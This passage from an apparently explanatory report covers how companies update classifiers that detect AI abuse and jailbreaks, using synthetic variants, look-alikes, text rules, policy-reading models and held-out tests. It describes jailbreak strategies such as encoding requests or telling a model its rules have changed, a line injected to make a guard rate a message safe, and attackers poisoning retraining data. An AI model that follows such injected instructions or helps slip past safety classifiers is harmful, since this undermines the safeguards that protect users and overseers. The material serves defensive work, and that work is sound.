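If only the abusive examples are synthetic, the classifier can also learn to detect model-written text rather than abuse. The same model should therefore write harmless examples too, from similar instructions. High scores on harmless text from that model suggest that the training set lacked such examples.

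### Checking that the labels are still true

A variant keeps its source's abusive label, but rewording can remove the abuse, whether a person or a model does it. Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers to extract answers to forbidden questions, then ran a sample of the testers' prompts on a model with no safety training. Only about 16% drew answers detailed enough to count as harmful, probably because the testers had changed what the questions meant to get past the classifiers. Training a classifier on such prompts with an abusive label would teach it to flag harmless questions.

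They checked their test prompts in a way that would also work for training data. They gave the reworded request and the original to a model without safeguards, compared the two answers, and dropped the reworded request if the answers didn't overlap enough. For a data-theft variant, a reviewer or a second model would fill in the aim field without seeing the source, and engineers would keep the variant only if the two entries agreed.

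Examples can also be wrongly labelled harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI on an open classifier for harmful requests, describes a model that refused, in Swahili, to translate a prompt. A filter that looked for English refusals missed it, and the refusal went into the data under a harmless label. The developers also reject or rewrite harmless examples that drift into usable instructions for harm. They log these cases because a category whose examples keep drifting may be badly defined.

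### Adding look-alikes

The sixth ingredient of the training set is look-alikes, which are harmless conversations that share wording or subject with the abusive ones. For Actor A, the obvious look-alikes are conversations with real security testers who use his phrase, claim authorisation as he did, and sometimes copy records to prove that a client's network is open.

For every narrow type of harmful request, HaloGuard's developers had a model write a harmless look-alike that kept the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible and changed only the intent. For hacking, the harmless examples include authorised testing, vulnerability reporting, incident response and defensive malware analysis. The developers also put the same pretexts, such as a claim of authorisation or an educational purpose, in both harmful and harmless examples, so that the pretext alone would not predict the label.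 For an early version, they had translated only the harmful examples into other languages, so the classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. They report an average false-positive rate of 4.3% on seven public benchmarks and say the smaller of their two models misses 9.5% of harmful prompts. These are the company's own figures for the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the paired examples.

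Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples from harmless categories improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the training set already contained a fixed pool of harmless data. This is probably because a classifier that scores harmless requests lower can use a lower threshold, and so catch more attacks, without raising more false alarms. Some of the examples counted as harmless were harmful requests about other subjects, such as hacking into hospitals, so that the classifier would learn to recognise chemical weapons in particular.

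Suppose engineers in the invented incident add 500 look-alikes containing A's phrase, half of which also ask to copy records. The table shows how strongly the phrase and the request count as evidence after each change, using the likelihood ratios from the earlier example. It leaves out synthetic variants. The last column gives the classifier's score for Actor B, who asks for records but doesn't use A's phrase.

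| Training data | Ratio for A's phrase | Ratio for the request | Score for Actor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 600 conversations | 1,800 | 70 | 4% |
| After weighting by script | 1,500 | 70 | 10% |
| With four past actors | about 400 | 70 | 25% |
| With 500 look-alikes | 36 | 56 | 21% |

The request becomes stronger evidence than the phrase only when the training set includes the look-alikes. A consultant who uses the phrase without asking for records would have scored 77% at first and now scores 6%. Actor B's score dips slightly in the last row because some harmless people in the training set now make his request too. The old threshold of 25% would therefore miss him, and the company has to reset the threshold whenever the mix of training data changes.

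A tester who uses the phrase and asks for records still scores 92%. More training on these two features won't fix that, because an honest tester and a liar can write the same sentence. The sequence of steps may distinguish them, since a tester usually goes on to write a report for the client, while an extortionist estimates a ransom. If it doesn't, somebody has to check whether the contract exists.

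Harmless look-alikes can also be too similar to real abuse. Sharma and colleagues left the output of their automated attack generator out of one training set because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the data noisier. Cunningham and colleagues still list synthetic data aimed at the boundary as future work. If a company leaves look-alikes out altogether, its review queue usually fills with security professionals soon after release. Reviewers can also test the classifier on look-alikes before release, provided that they keep those examples out of training.

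### Keeping the older training data

The last step is to combine the new examples with the data from earlier versions. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes the same weights that earlier examples set. If the new examples are all about data theft, nothing in the training preserves what the model learned about fraud or propaganda, and its recall on those can fall. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

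Engineers can prevent much of it by mixing old examples into every round of training, or by retraining from scratch on everything. Either way, the older labels need checking against the current policy. Sharma and colleagues found that starting from a model already trained to avoid harm gave worse classifiers than starting from one that had only learned to predict text, probably because the first model had already learned a different definition of harm. Old labels based on an abandoned definition could make a classifier worse in a similar way.

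HaloGuard's English training mix aimed for 30% harmful examples, 40% harmless examples close to a harmful category and 30% ordinary harmless requests. Abuse is a far smaller share of real traffic, so a classifier trained on real proportions would see very few abusive examples in each round. Sharma and colleagues suggest separate tests for older types of attack, because a new classifier can be better overall and worse at one of them. A company that threw away its old data would see this result. Sharma and colleagues add that they have not confirmed all of their practical advice in controlled experiments.

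### When the attacker writes the training data

Unlike most training data, A's 600 conversations came from a person who wants the detector to fail. An attacker who expects the company to learn from his conversations has some influence over what it learns. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can poison pipelines that retrain a classifier on their text, so that it flags harmless users or misses abuse. Generating training data from written categories is less exposed, because the attacker's text is never used.

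The other safeguards depend on **provenance records**. For every training example, the company should record the actor, account and incident it came from and who labelled it. For a synthetic variant, it should also record the original conversation and the model that generated the variant. HaloGuard's developers keep similar fields for each record, including its source, how they generated it and which example it is paired with. These records let an engineer trace a strange result to one source.

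**Limits per account** restrict how much any one source can change the classifier. A limit on each account does little against someone with 12, so it should apply to the combined total from all the accounts that investigators have linked. Synthetic variants should count towards the limit of the conversation they came from, because a model could otherwise turn one conversation into hundreds of examples. If five actors have equal weight, A supplies 20% of the abusive weight. If examples written from categories then make up four-fifths of that weight, his share falls to 4%.

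A person should review the actor's text before a model rewrites it, and then review a sample of the rewritten variants. The reviewer compares each sampled variant's aim with the aim recorded for its source. If the aims differ, the reviewer should drop the variant and recheck the source, because a faulty source may have produced other bad examples.

**Comparing the classifier with one trained without the new data** can catch problems that no reviewer would notice in single examples. Engineers train both from the same starting point, one with A's conversations and everything derived from them, and one without. They run both on a large sample of ordinary traffic, list the conversations whose scores changed most and sort these by subject, language and format. The sorted list can reveal errors that barely change the overall false-positive rate. On the platform with a million conversations a day,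 a new classifier might flag all 200 harmless conversations about some small technical field. These would stand out in the list but raise the overall rate only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The comparison can only reveal changes in the kinds of text that the sample contains, so a problem may still turn up months later. If the company has kept its provenance records, engineers can then remove everything from the suspect source and retrain.

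## Choosing the kind of update, from a text rule to a fine-tuned classifier

Retraining a classifier is one of the slowest changes a company can make after an incident. An analyst could write a text rule for Actor A's stock phrase within minutes of reading his conversations, while annotating all 600 and gathering look-alikes may take days. But the faster an update is, the more closely it usually follows the wording the company has already seen. The choice depends partly on whether the company next expects the same actor or other people with the same aim.

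### Seven kinds of update

The speeds in the table are rough estimates, and they assume that the company already runs the software each option needs.

| Update | Speed | Main cost | How to undo it | Reach beyond the observed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rule | Minutes | False alarms from people who use the same words | Delete the rule | Very little |
| Similarity search against known attacks | Hours | Comparing every conversation with the stored ones | Remove the stored attacks | Close rewordings |
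| Examples in the classifier's prompt | Hours | More text for the classifier to read each time | Remove the examples | Rewordings and some changes of structure |
| Changed written policy | Hours | Heavy computing for each conversation | Restore the old text | Potentially any wording of the aim |
| New threshold | Minutes | More conversations to review | Restore the old value | Only abuse that already scores near the threshold |
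| Fine-tuning | Days | Building and testing the training set | Return to the previous version | Depends on the training data |
| Behaviour or account signals | Days to weeks | Keeping and joining account records | Switch off the signal | Doesn't depend on wording |

A similarity search flags a new conversation if its embedding is close to the embedding of one of Actor A's conversations. It can catch a reworded script, but it may also flag a security consultant who describes the same kind of job.

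Some classifiers are language models that take a prompt, so engineers can add examples to the prompt without changing any weights. When a new conversation arrives, software picks the most similar past attacks, labels them as abusive, and places them in the prompt before the new conversation.

A new threshold takes effect immediately but applies to everyone. In the invented incident, Actor B scored 21% after engineers added look-alikes, just below the 25% threshold. Lowering the threshold to 20% would catch him, but it would also flag every harmless conversation that contains a request to copy records. Those make up 1% of all conversations, or about 10,000 a day on a platform with a million conversations a day.

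Signals based on behaviour or accounts use what a person does over time. An account that maps a network in one session, copies a database in another and estimates a ransom in a third gives a detector evidence that Actor A's phrase can't provide, and Actor B would probably show a similar pattern. But the pattern takes time to form, so the theft may be over before the signal is strong enough to act on.

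### RapidResponseBench

RapidResponseBench, which Peng and colleagues published in November 2024, appears to be the first controlled comparison of several of these updates. The researchers let each jailbreak defence learn from a few successful examples of a jailbreak and then measured how many further attempts got through.

The team used six published attack strategies. One has a language model rewrite a request until it works, and another hides the request inside a coding task. The others encode the request, tell the model that its rules have changed, fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, or steer a conversation gradually towards the forbidden subject. The team ran them all on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The defences learned from the first set. The second tested them against the same strategies on new requests. The third was a harder test because the team also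 modified each strategy, for example by switching to a different code or adding misspellings.

The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta, screened each prompt before the target model received it, and a separate model judged whether the reply was harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that passed the guard and produced a harmful reply.

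| Defence | How it worked | Effect of modifying the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a pattern for each attack, with up to five tries, and the team kept only patterns that matched no known harmless prompt | Large loss of effectiveness |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier scored the embedding of each prompt | Large loss |
| Examples in the guard's prompt | The guard saw the five most similar known attacks before judging | Smaller loss |
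| Added instructions | Claude wrote a reminder of the target's principles, which the system appended to the user's prompt | Sometimes worked better than before |
| Fine-tuned guard | The team trained Llama Guard 2 on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless prompts | Smaller loss, and the best result overall |

All five defences learned from synthetic variants as well as from the observed attacks. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The team then reset the guard's threshold so that the system refused as many prompts as it had before, because a defence could otherwise look better simply by blocking more.

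After one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on modified ones. Text rules were the other strong defence against unchanged strategies, cutting success more than fifteenfold after one example, but modified attacks got past them much more easily. All five defences still did better against modified attacks than the original system, and most improved with more examples.

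To measure the effect on ordinary users, the researchers ran the defences on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT queries with inappropriate content filtered out. Every defence raised the refusal rate by an amount the researchers judged acceptable, and fine-tuning raised it very little. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and the researchers note that fine-tuning probably did well partly because the guard adapted to that collection. A filtered collection is also likely to contain few harmless queries that resemble abuse, so a company whose customers include security testers could see many more false alarms than the benchmark suggests.

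With one observed example of each strategy, adding the maximum number of synthetic variants cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over the same and modified strategies. In the test without variants, the team repeated the single observed attack until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from variety and not from volume. The variants roughly halved attack success against text rules and the embedding classifier. Attack success against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower when the strongest model wrote the variants than when the weakest did, though it did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. Using a stronger model barely helped the other defences.

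### How much carries over to abuse detection

The modified attacks closely resemble the originals. One adds more examples of a model complying, and another hides the request in a paragraph instead of a script. The researchers chose these changes before any defence existed, whereas a real attacker would keep changing a prompt until it got past the defence in place. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design new strategies around it.

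A more basic difference is that the benchmark repeats a known strategy with a new request, whereas Actor B shares Actor A's aim but not his wording. The 93.6% figure therefore measures how well a guard recognises an altered disguise, not whether a classifier trained on A would find B.

The researchers report that many of the variants were unfaithful to the original attack. In one, the encoded text was a vague question about ensuring secure access to a network. Training on it with an attack label would teach the guard to block encoded messages whatever they contain. That may be tolerable for jailbreaks, since few ordinary users encode their messages, but the equivalent for Actor A would be a classifier that blocks anyone claiming to be a security tester.

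The benchmark also assumes that the company can recognise a successful attack afterwards, even if not in time to stop the reply. A jailbreak that produces bomb-making instructions is easy to recognise. But in the dating-app case, no single exchange revealed the abuse, and a company can't update a detector on cases it never notices.

Finally, the target models date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers also say rapid response is more likely to work when each failure does little harm, because the company can fix the weakness before much damage accumulates. They consider it inadequate on its own if one harmful reply could cause serious damage. For example, a company has time to respond to a data thief who needs dozens of sessions, but not to one who needs a single answer.

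### Later tests of fine-tuning

Anthropic adopted the method for the AI Safety Level 3 protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which are meant to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the company ranks newly found jailbreaks by severity and aims to strengthen its classifiers against them within days to weeks. It also states that training on variants helps less against attacks unlike those observed.

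Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a larger test, which used about 16,000 prompts written by the outside testers who had attacked Sharma and colleagues' classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants of the attacks in the earlier half, trained on these and tested on the later half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This test is more realistic than a set of planned modifications, since the later prompts came from people still looking for a way through. But a tester who was active throughout could have prompts in both halves. If testers repeated their own habits, the classifier could score well by learning them, so the result may overstate performance against newcomers. The update also raised false positives on one set of difficult science questions, mostly in biology, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believes that more examples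 of harmless advanced biology would reduce this, but does not report trying it.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days. Anthropic's plan allows one to ten days for most classifier adjustments and weeks to months for attacks that need a new kind of defence. Most of the delay in fine-tuning therefore comes from preparing data, testing and release, not from training.

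Anthropic can tolerate this delay because it assumes that someone building such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It expects an effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It accepts that its protection is weaker where a little help would be enough. These are the company's own estimates, and they depend on the same condition that Peng and colleagues set.

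Some detectors also trigger their own updates. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested a fixed guard, Meta's Llama Guard. It blocked 72% of 100 harmful requests in plain language, but 50%, 20% and 12% when the researchers disguised the requests in three ways. Their own system measures how far each new prompt lies from its training data and fine-tunes itself, again with LoRA, on the unusually distant ones. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two update steps, compared with four for Llama Guard. After all the updates, AdaptiveGuard still had a median F1 of 85% on the kinds of prompt it had originally learned.

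Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a more complete version of this process in a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write some 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. Other software checks these and keeps the ones that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones. The company then trains a new classifier on these and everything it kept from earlier rounds. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training text.

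Each round starts from the same base model instead of the latest classifier, so the company can undo a bad update by going back to the previous version. Ming and colleagues tested the result on three attacks published by other researchers that the system had never trained on. The classifier's F1 scores rose from between 71% and 82% before the updates to between 92% and 97% after them. These attacks were new examples of disguises that the company had already trained against, as in Peng and colleagues' test on unchanged strategies. Training on one threat did little to improve detection of unrelated ones. The first round, which covered requests rewritten in classical Chinese, raised F1 on false claims about territorial sovereignty only from 21.6% to 24.6%. The next round, which covered that subject, raised it to 99%.

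In the study's comparison, AdaptiveGuard had an F1 of 18.8% on the territorial claims. These claims read like ordinary text, so its detector did not flag them as unusual and never triggered an update. It would miss an actor whose prompts look like normal business for the same reason. The developers of a commercial product ran this comparison against a rival method, so it is better evidence of that weakness than of how the two systems would rank elsewhere. The Sangfor system handles only a single request or exchange, so it could not learn the sequence of steps in a data theft.

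Ming and colleagues also argue that new attacks match none of a company's accumulated rules, and that systems that store past attacks recognise variants poorly. They tested neither type of system. Peng and colleagues' results support the argument about text rules.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

A conventional classifier learns a policy only from labelled examples. A reasoning classifier instead takes the written policy as input with each conversation and reasons about whether the conversation breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models of this kind, released in October 2025, which return a decision and the reasoning behind it. A company can change what they detect by editing the policy text. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and reports that it can update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier.

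OpenAI recommends the approach for new or changing harms, for subjects too subtle for a small classifier, and for cases with too few examples to train on, provided that speed matters less than a well-explained decision. A single incident often fits this description. After the incident with Actor A, the company could add a paragraph against copying records from a network the user has no right to enter, whatever reason the user gives. The paragraph would contain none of A's text, so it should also apply to Actor B. The person writing it can still overfit, though. A policy against "users who claim to be authorised testers and number their instructions" would describe A's habits and miss B.

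Policy-reading models still make many mistakes. In a test from OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), models had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger open model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, the smaller one on 43.6% and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. Accuracy on a single policy would be higher, and is more relevant after one incident. On two public test sets, the open models had F1 scores between 79% and 83%. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform them. One actor's conversations will rarely provide that many, so a changed policy may be the better option at first and a trained classifier later.

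The other drawback is the amount of computing required. At some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing. The company reduces this by having small, fast classifiers select what Safety Reasoner reads. Cunningham and colleagues likewise run their more compute-intensive classifier only on exchanges that a lighter one has flagged. Whatever the fast classifier misses never reaches the policy reader, which limits the recall of the whole system. If the fast classifier selects 90% of data-theft conversations and the policy reader recognises 80% of those, overall recall is 72%.

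A classifier that follows written instructions may also follow the attacker's. Peng and colleagues got one of their jailbreaks past Llama Guard 2 by adding a line to the prompt telling the guard to rate the message as safe. In a related test, OpenAI checked whether its open models would resist user messages written to override the system's instructions. The larger model resisted about 73% of the time and the smaller about 51%, both worse than the general-purpose models they came from. The models were acting as chatbots in this test, so the figures suggest a risk for classifiers but don't measure it. A company using this kind of classifier should include such attempts among its test conversations.

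### When a narrow rule is worth adding

A rule that flags A's phrase would miss nearly all of Actor B's conversations. It is still worth adding temporarily, because A may return with his old instructions before a retrained classifier is ready. Reviewers can also see which words matched and explain the flag to a customer who complains. Anthropic lists filtering by text pattern among the layers it might add if its classifiers prove too easy to bypass.

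Even for this limited purpose, the rule would produce many false alarms if it ran on all traffic. The phrase appears in 0.05% of harmless conversations, so on a platform with a million conversations a day the rule would flag about 500 harmless ones, more than twice the number of abusive conversations of every kind. Most returning actors have to open new accounts, so the company could apply the rule only to accounts opened since the ban. If those accounts produce 4% of harmless traffic, false alarms would fall to about 20 a day. Before narrowing the rule, the company should run it once over past traffic, in case A has older accounts that investigators haven't linked to him. It should also send matches to a reviewer instead of blocking them automatically, because A could use a visible block to work out which words to change.

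The rule should expire, perhaps 60 days after the ban, unless a reviewer has recently confirmed that one of its matches was abuse. Once A has rewritten his instructions, the rule catches only innocent people. False positives from old rules also add up. The text-rule defence in RapidResponseBench kept every pattern that passed its checks and blocked a prompt if any of them matched. If a company kept 1,000 rules and each flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000, no single rule would look like a problem, but together they could flag nearly 1% of harmless traffic, or almost 10,000 conversations a day.

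The rule should also have a named owner who reads the matches and decides whether to renew it. The owner is most likely to notice if ordinary users start writing the same phrase, for instance because somebody has published A's instructions as a template.

The company shouldn't count the rule as protection against data theft in general, or close the incident because the rule is running. It should report the rule's matches separately from the classifier's recall, or a month in which A returned ten times would look like an improvement in detecting theft. It should also mark the matches as found by the rule. They all contain A's phrase, so if they enter the next training set unmarked, the classifier will learn to rely on the phrase, which the rule was meant to prevent.

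### Matching the update to the case

A company can combine several updates. In response to Actor A, it might add the rule on the first day, change the policy within a week and release a fine-tuned classifier when the training set is ready. It can test a policy change and a fine-tuned classifier on the same labelled conversations, and if the policy change does as well, the company may not need to retrain.

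| Situation | Update to choose | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|
| The same actor is likely to return with the same instructions | Text rule | An expiry date, a named owner and a reviewer for the matches |
| The actor returns and lightly rewords his script | Similarity search | Harmless conversations on the same subject don't score as close matches |
| There are few examples, and the aim is easy to describe | Changed policy | A fast classifier can pick out the conversations worth reading closely |
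| There are few examples, and the aim is hard to put into words | Examples in the classifier's prompt | The examples come from more than one actor, or from variants with different pretexts |
| The classifier already scores the new abuse just below the threshold | New threshold | Reviewers can handle the extra false alarms |
| Other people are likely to attempt the same abuse for months | Fine-tuning | The training set includes several actors, look-alikes and older data |
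| Each conversation looks harmless by itself | Behaviour or account signals | The company keeps enough account history to connect the steps |
| One success could cause serious harm | Safeguards already in place before an attack, such as classifiers that block replies and checks on who gets access | Updates after an incident only add to these |

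## Splitting the data so that the test measures new attackers

However a company updates its detector, it needs to know whether the new version will catch attackers who weren't in the training data. A test can measure this only if engineers keep all of the test attackers' conversations out of training.

### Why a random split misleads

Actor A's 600 conversations use 40 scripts, one of which he pasted 300 times. If engineers put a random 80% of the conversations into the training set and the rest into the test set, about 240 copies of the common script go into training and 60 into the test. The other 39 scripts have about eight conversations each, and the chance that all eight from a given script go into the test set is about one in 400,000. Almost all of the 120 test conversations therefore have a near-copy in the training set, and a detector could score close to 100% by memorising the 40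 scripts.

Repeating the split doesn't help, because the same scripts are on both sides every time. An engineer who repeats it ten times might measure a recall between 88% and 92% each time and be wrongly reassured by the narrow range. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial aimed largely at medical researchers, gives the general rule that engineers should hold out whatever will be new when the model is in use. If 600 brain recordings come from 30 people and the claim is about new people, the sample size is 30, and if the claim is about new attackers, A's 600 conversations are a sample of one.

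### Six ways to split the data

| Split by | What training has not seen | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Some conversations by known actors | The detector recognises more of the same material |
| Account | Some accounts of known actors | It would recognise a known actor who opens a new account |
| Near-duplicate group | Some scripts | It would recognise a known actor who writes a new script |
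| Actor | Some people, with all their accounts | It would recognise a different person with the same aim |
| Pretext | Some cover stories | It doesn't need a familiar cover story |
| Date | Everything after a cut-off | It would work on later traffic, which may include known actors |

Splitting the data by account would put Actor A's phrase in both the training and test sets, because he wrote from all 12 of his accounts. This split is the right test of whether the company will notice A's return, but it provides no evidence about how well the classifier would detect Actor B.

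Splitting by near-duplicate group requires a measure of similarity. In *Gate AI*, an account of how they test their own prompt-attack detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) cut each text into overlapping runs of five characters. Two texts go into the same group if they share at least about 80% of these runs, and if X matches Y and Y matches Z, all three go into one group. They run the test once with a random split and once with whole groups kept together. The difference between the two F1 scores estimates how much of the random-split score came from near-copies, though they note that it is uninformative when the data contains no near-copies. A grouped split still leaves A in both the training and test data, because a script he rewrote completely falls into a different group.

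When engineers split the data by pretext, they have to hold out the harmless conversations that use a pretext along with the abusive ones. If they hold out the abusive conversations in which the user claims to be a security tester but leave the harmless ones in training, the classifier will learn that the claim is a sign of innocence. It will then do worse on the test than it would on a pretext it had never seen.

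Splitting the data by date tests how well a classifier works on later data. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict the flight of small drones, points out that random folds can be suitable for filling gaps within a known period, while many forecasts need a test on later data. But a date split alone doesn't guarantee that the people in the test set are new, which was the weakness of Anthropic's test on its outside testers' later prompts. Engineers can fix this by training on incidents before the cut-off and testing only on actors whom the company first saw after it. This leaves fewer actors to test on, but it is the closest of these designs to what happens after release.

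### Leaving out one incident at a time

Testing a classifier on an attacker it hasn't seen requires data from more than one incident. A company with an archive of past incidents can run a leave-one-incident-out test, in which it treats each incident in turn as if it hadn't happened yet. The test has eight steps.

1. Group the archive by actor. If investigators have linked two incidents to the same person, treat them as one, or that person will be in both training and test.
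2. Write down the whole update procedure, including how to weight scripts, generate variants, add look-alikes and choose the threshold.
3. Remove one incident and everything that came from it. That includes its synthetic variants, look-alikes written to match it, text rules based on it, and any paragraph that it added to the written policy.
4. Run the procedure on the remaining incidents, starting from a model that never saw the removed one. The classifier in production is usually unsuitable, because it has learned from the older incidents.
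5. Set the threshold on harmless conversations kept out of training, so that the detector flags a fixed share of them, such as 0.1%.
6. Score the removed incident and record the recall, as well as how many conversations the actor had before the first flag.
7. Put the incident back, remove the next one and repeat.
8. When every incident has had its turn, train the detector for release on the whole archive.

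The third step depends on the provenance records described earlier.

The detector for release is trained on every incident in the archive, so none are left to test it on. The results therefore describe the training procedure rather than the detector itself, but they are still the best available estimate of how the detector will perform on a new attacker.

Suppose the company runs this test on Actor A and the four earlier data thieves, here called C, D, E and F. It leaves out the 180 small technical jobs among A's conversations, which a detector that judges one conversation at a time can't be expected to catch. These results are invented too.

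| Actor left out | Abusive conversations | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | 357 | 85% |
| C | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| D | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| E | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| F | 40 | 30 | 75% |

Recall is 75% if engineers pool all the conversations, because A wrote most of them, and 57% if they average over the actors. Goehausen and Sousa report both averages for their detector, since a large gap between them shows that a few big sources dominate the total. The average over actors is the relevant one for a claim about new attackers, but E's 10% is the most useful number in the table. Somebody should read E's conversations to find out why training on the other four actors didn't prepare the detector for them. If E wrote in another language, for example, the company knows what data to look for next.

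Most of the work is training one detector per incident. Anthropic reported that building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, so 20 incidents would take 10 to 13 hours, not counting evaluation. If that is too long, engineers can start with the incidents that are least like the rest. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) proposes a way to measure the distance between two groups of accounts using only their posting histories, without labels. Detectors trained on one group tended to do worse on the other as the distance increased, with a rank correlation of −0.58. Engineers can use this distance to choose which incidents to test first, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace the test.

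### A leave-one-out test on 18 datasets

No company has published a leave-one-incident-out test on its own abuse cases. The nearest public equivalent, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), uses whole datasets in place of incidents. It covers 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful material, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads. The harmless ones include office emails and ordinary questions.

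Fomin, of the security company Zenity, fed each prompt to a language model and recorded its activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. He then trained a linear classifier on them, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. He used simple classifiers to keep the focus on how the test was set up.

The main measure is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In ordinary cross-validation, which splits all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin instead tested on each whole dataset after training only on the others, it was 0.912. The detector then ranked 8.8% of malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%.

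Those figures are for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Across four models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 points for Qwen-3.5-2B. All four had a cross-validation AUC above 0.99, so the usual test could not have shown which model would do worst on new data.

Six of the datasets had official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each one with and without its training data. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points without that data. This comparison is approximate because the two scores come from different samples of the same dataset. The results also varied unpredictably between models. When neither classifier had trained on one collection of instructions hidden in tool results, the one built on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in it and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

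### Which features survive when a dataset is removed

Fomin also looked for the features behind the gap. Single activations are hard to interpret, so he used a sparse autoencoder, a second model that converts the activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play or email formatting. He then trained a classifier on these features and examined its weights.

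His measure, coefficient retention, tests whether a feature's weight depends on one dataset. Let *w* be the weight when the classifier is trained on all the datasets, and *w*(−*i*) the weight when dataset *i* is left out. Retention is the lowest value of *w*(−*i*)/*w* over all the datasets. For example, if a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full classifier, 0.1 when one particular dataset is left out and about 1.8 when any one of the others is left out, its retention is 0.05. If leaving out a dataset reverses the sign of the weight, retention is negative.

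Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. These percentages depend on the cut-off, and on Llama a cut-off of 0.3 gave 14% and one of 0.7 gave 56%. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active noticeably more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so an engineer checking only for that difference would have accepted them as signs of an attack.

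Most of the 14 came from datasets in which every prompt is malicious, so anything that identifies the source also predicts the label. A classifier trained to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The data from an incident has the same problem, since all of A's conversations are abusive.

An engineer could compute retention over incidents in the same way, by comparing each feature's weight with and without A's data. Retention would probably be near zero for A's phrase and much higher for the request to copy records. A fine-tuned language model has no short list of weights to compare, but the engineer can train a simple linear classifier on the same conversations and use it as a probe.

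However, Fomin's results limit what we can conclude from retention. When he removed the 14 shortcuts and tested again, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. He therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The apparent overlap between features fits what Wiegand and colleagues suspected after deleting biased words from the hate-speech data.

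Fomin repeated the comparison on five datasets that each contain a reasonable mixture of harmless and malicious examples, and the gap was still 12.5 points. So adding harmless look-alikes probably won't close the gap by itself.

Third, the standard remedies failed. Fomin tried seven, including training the classifier to ignore which dataset a prompt came from, changing the weights of the examples and balancing the two classes. Their effects on held-out accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 1.75, which came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Deleting 16 random directions lowered accuracy very little, which suggests that some of the information identifying a source also helps to identify an attack. Giving every dataset the same total weight lowered accuracy by a point. That is some evidence against giving every actor equal weight,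 although Fomin had capped most of his datasets at 10,000 prompts, so none was as dominant as one attacker with 300 copies of a script.

Holding out a dataset is also different from holding out an attacker. A dataset usually has many authors and its own formatting and collection method, so removing it can take a whole type of attack out of the training data. The gap may therefore be smaller for a new attacker with a familiar aim. It could also be larger, since Fomin notes that datasets built by similar methods make the test too easy. The attackers in his data were also not reacting to the detector.

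### Held-out tests on campaigns

Some studies of other kinds of abuse have held out real operators, and their results disagree. Tian and Rizoiu used archives of covert state-backed campaigns that Twitter had taken down. Detectors trained and tested on the same state's accounts had a mean F1 between 0.84 and 0.92. When they were trained on one state and tested on another, their mean F1 fell to between 0.52 and 0.55. Nobody in the archives was adapting to these detectors, so the whole drop came from learning features specific to one operator.

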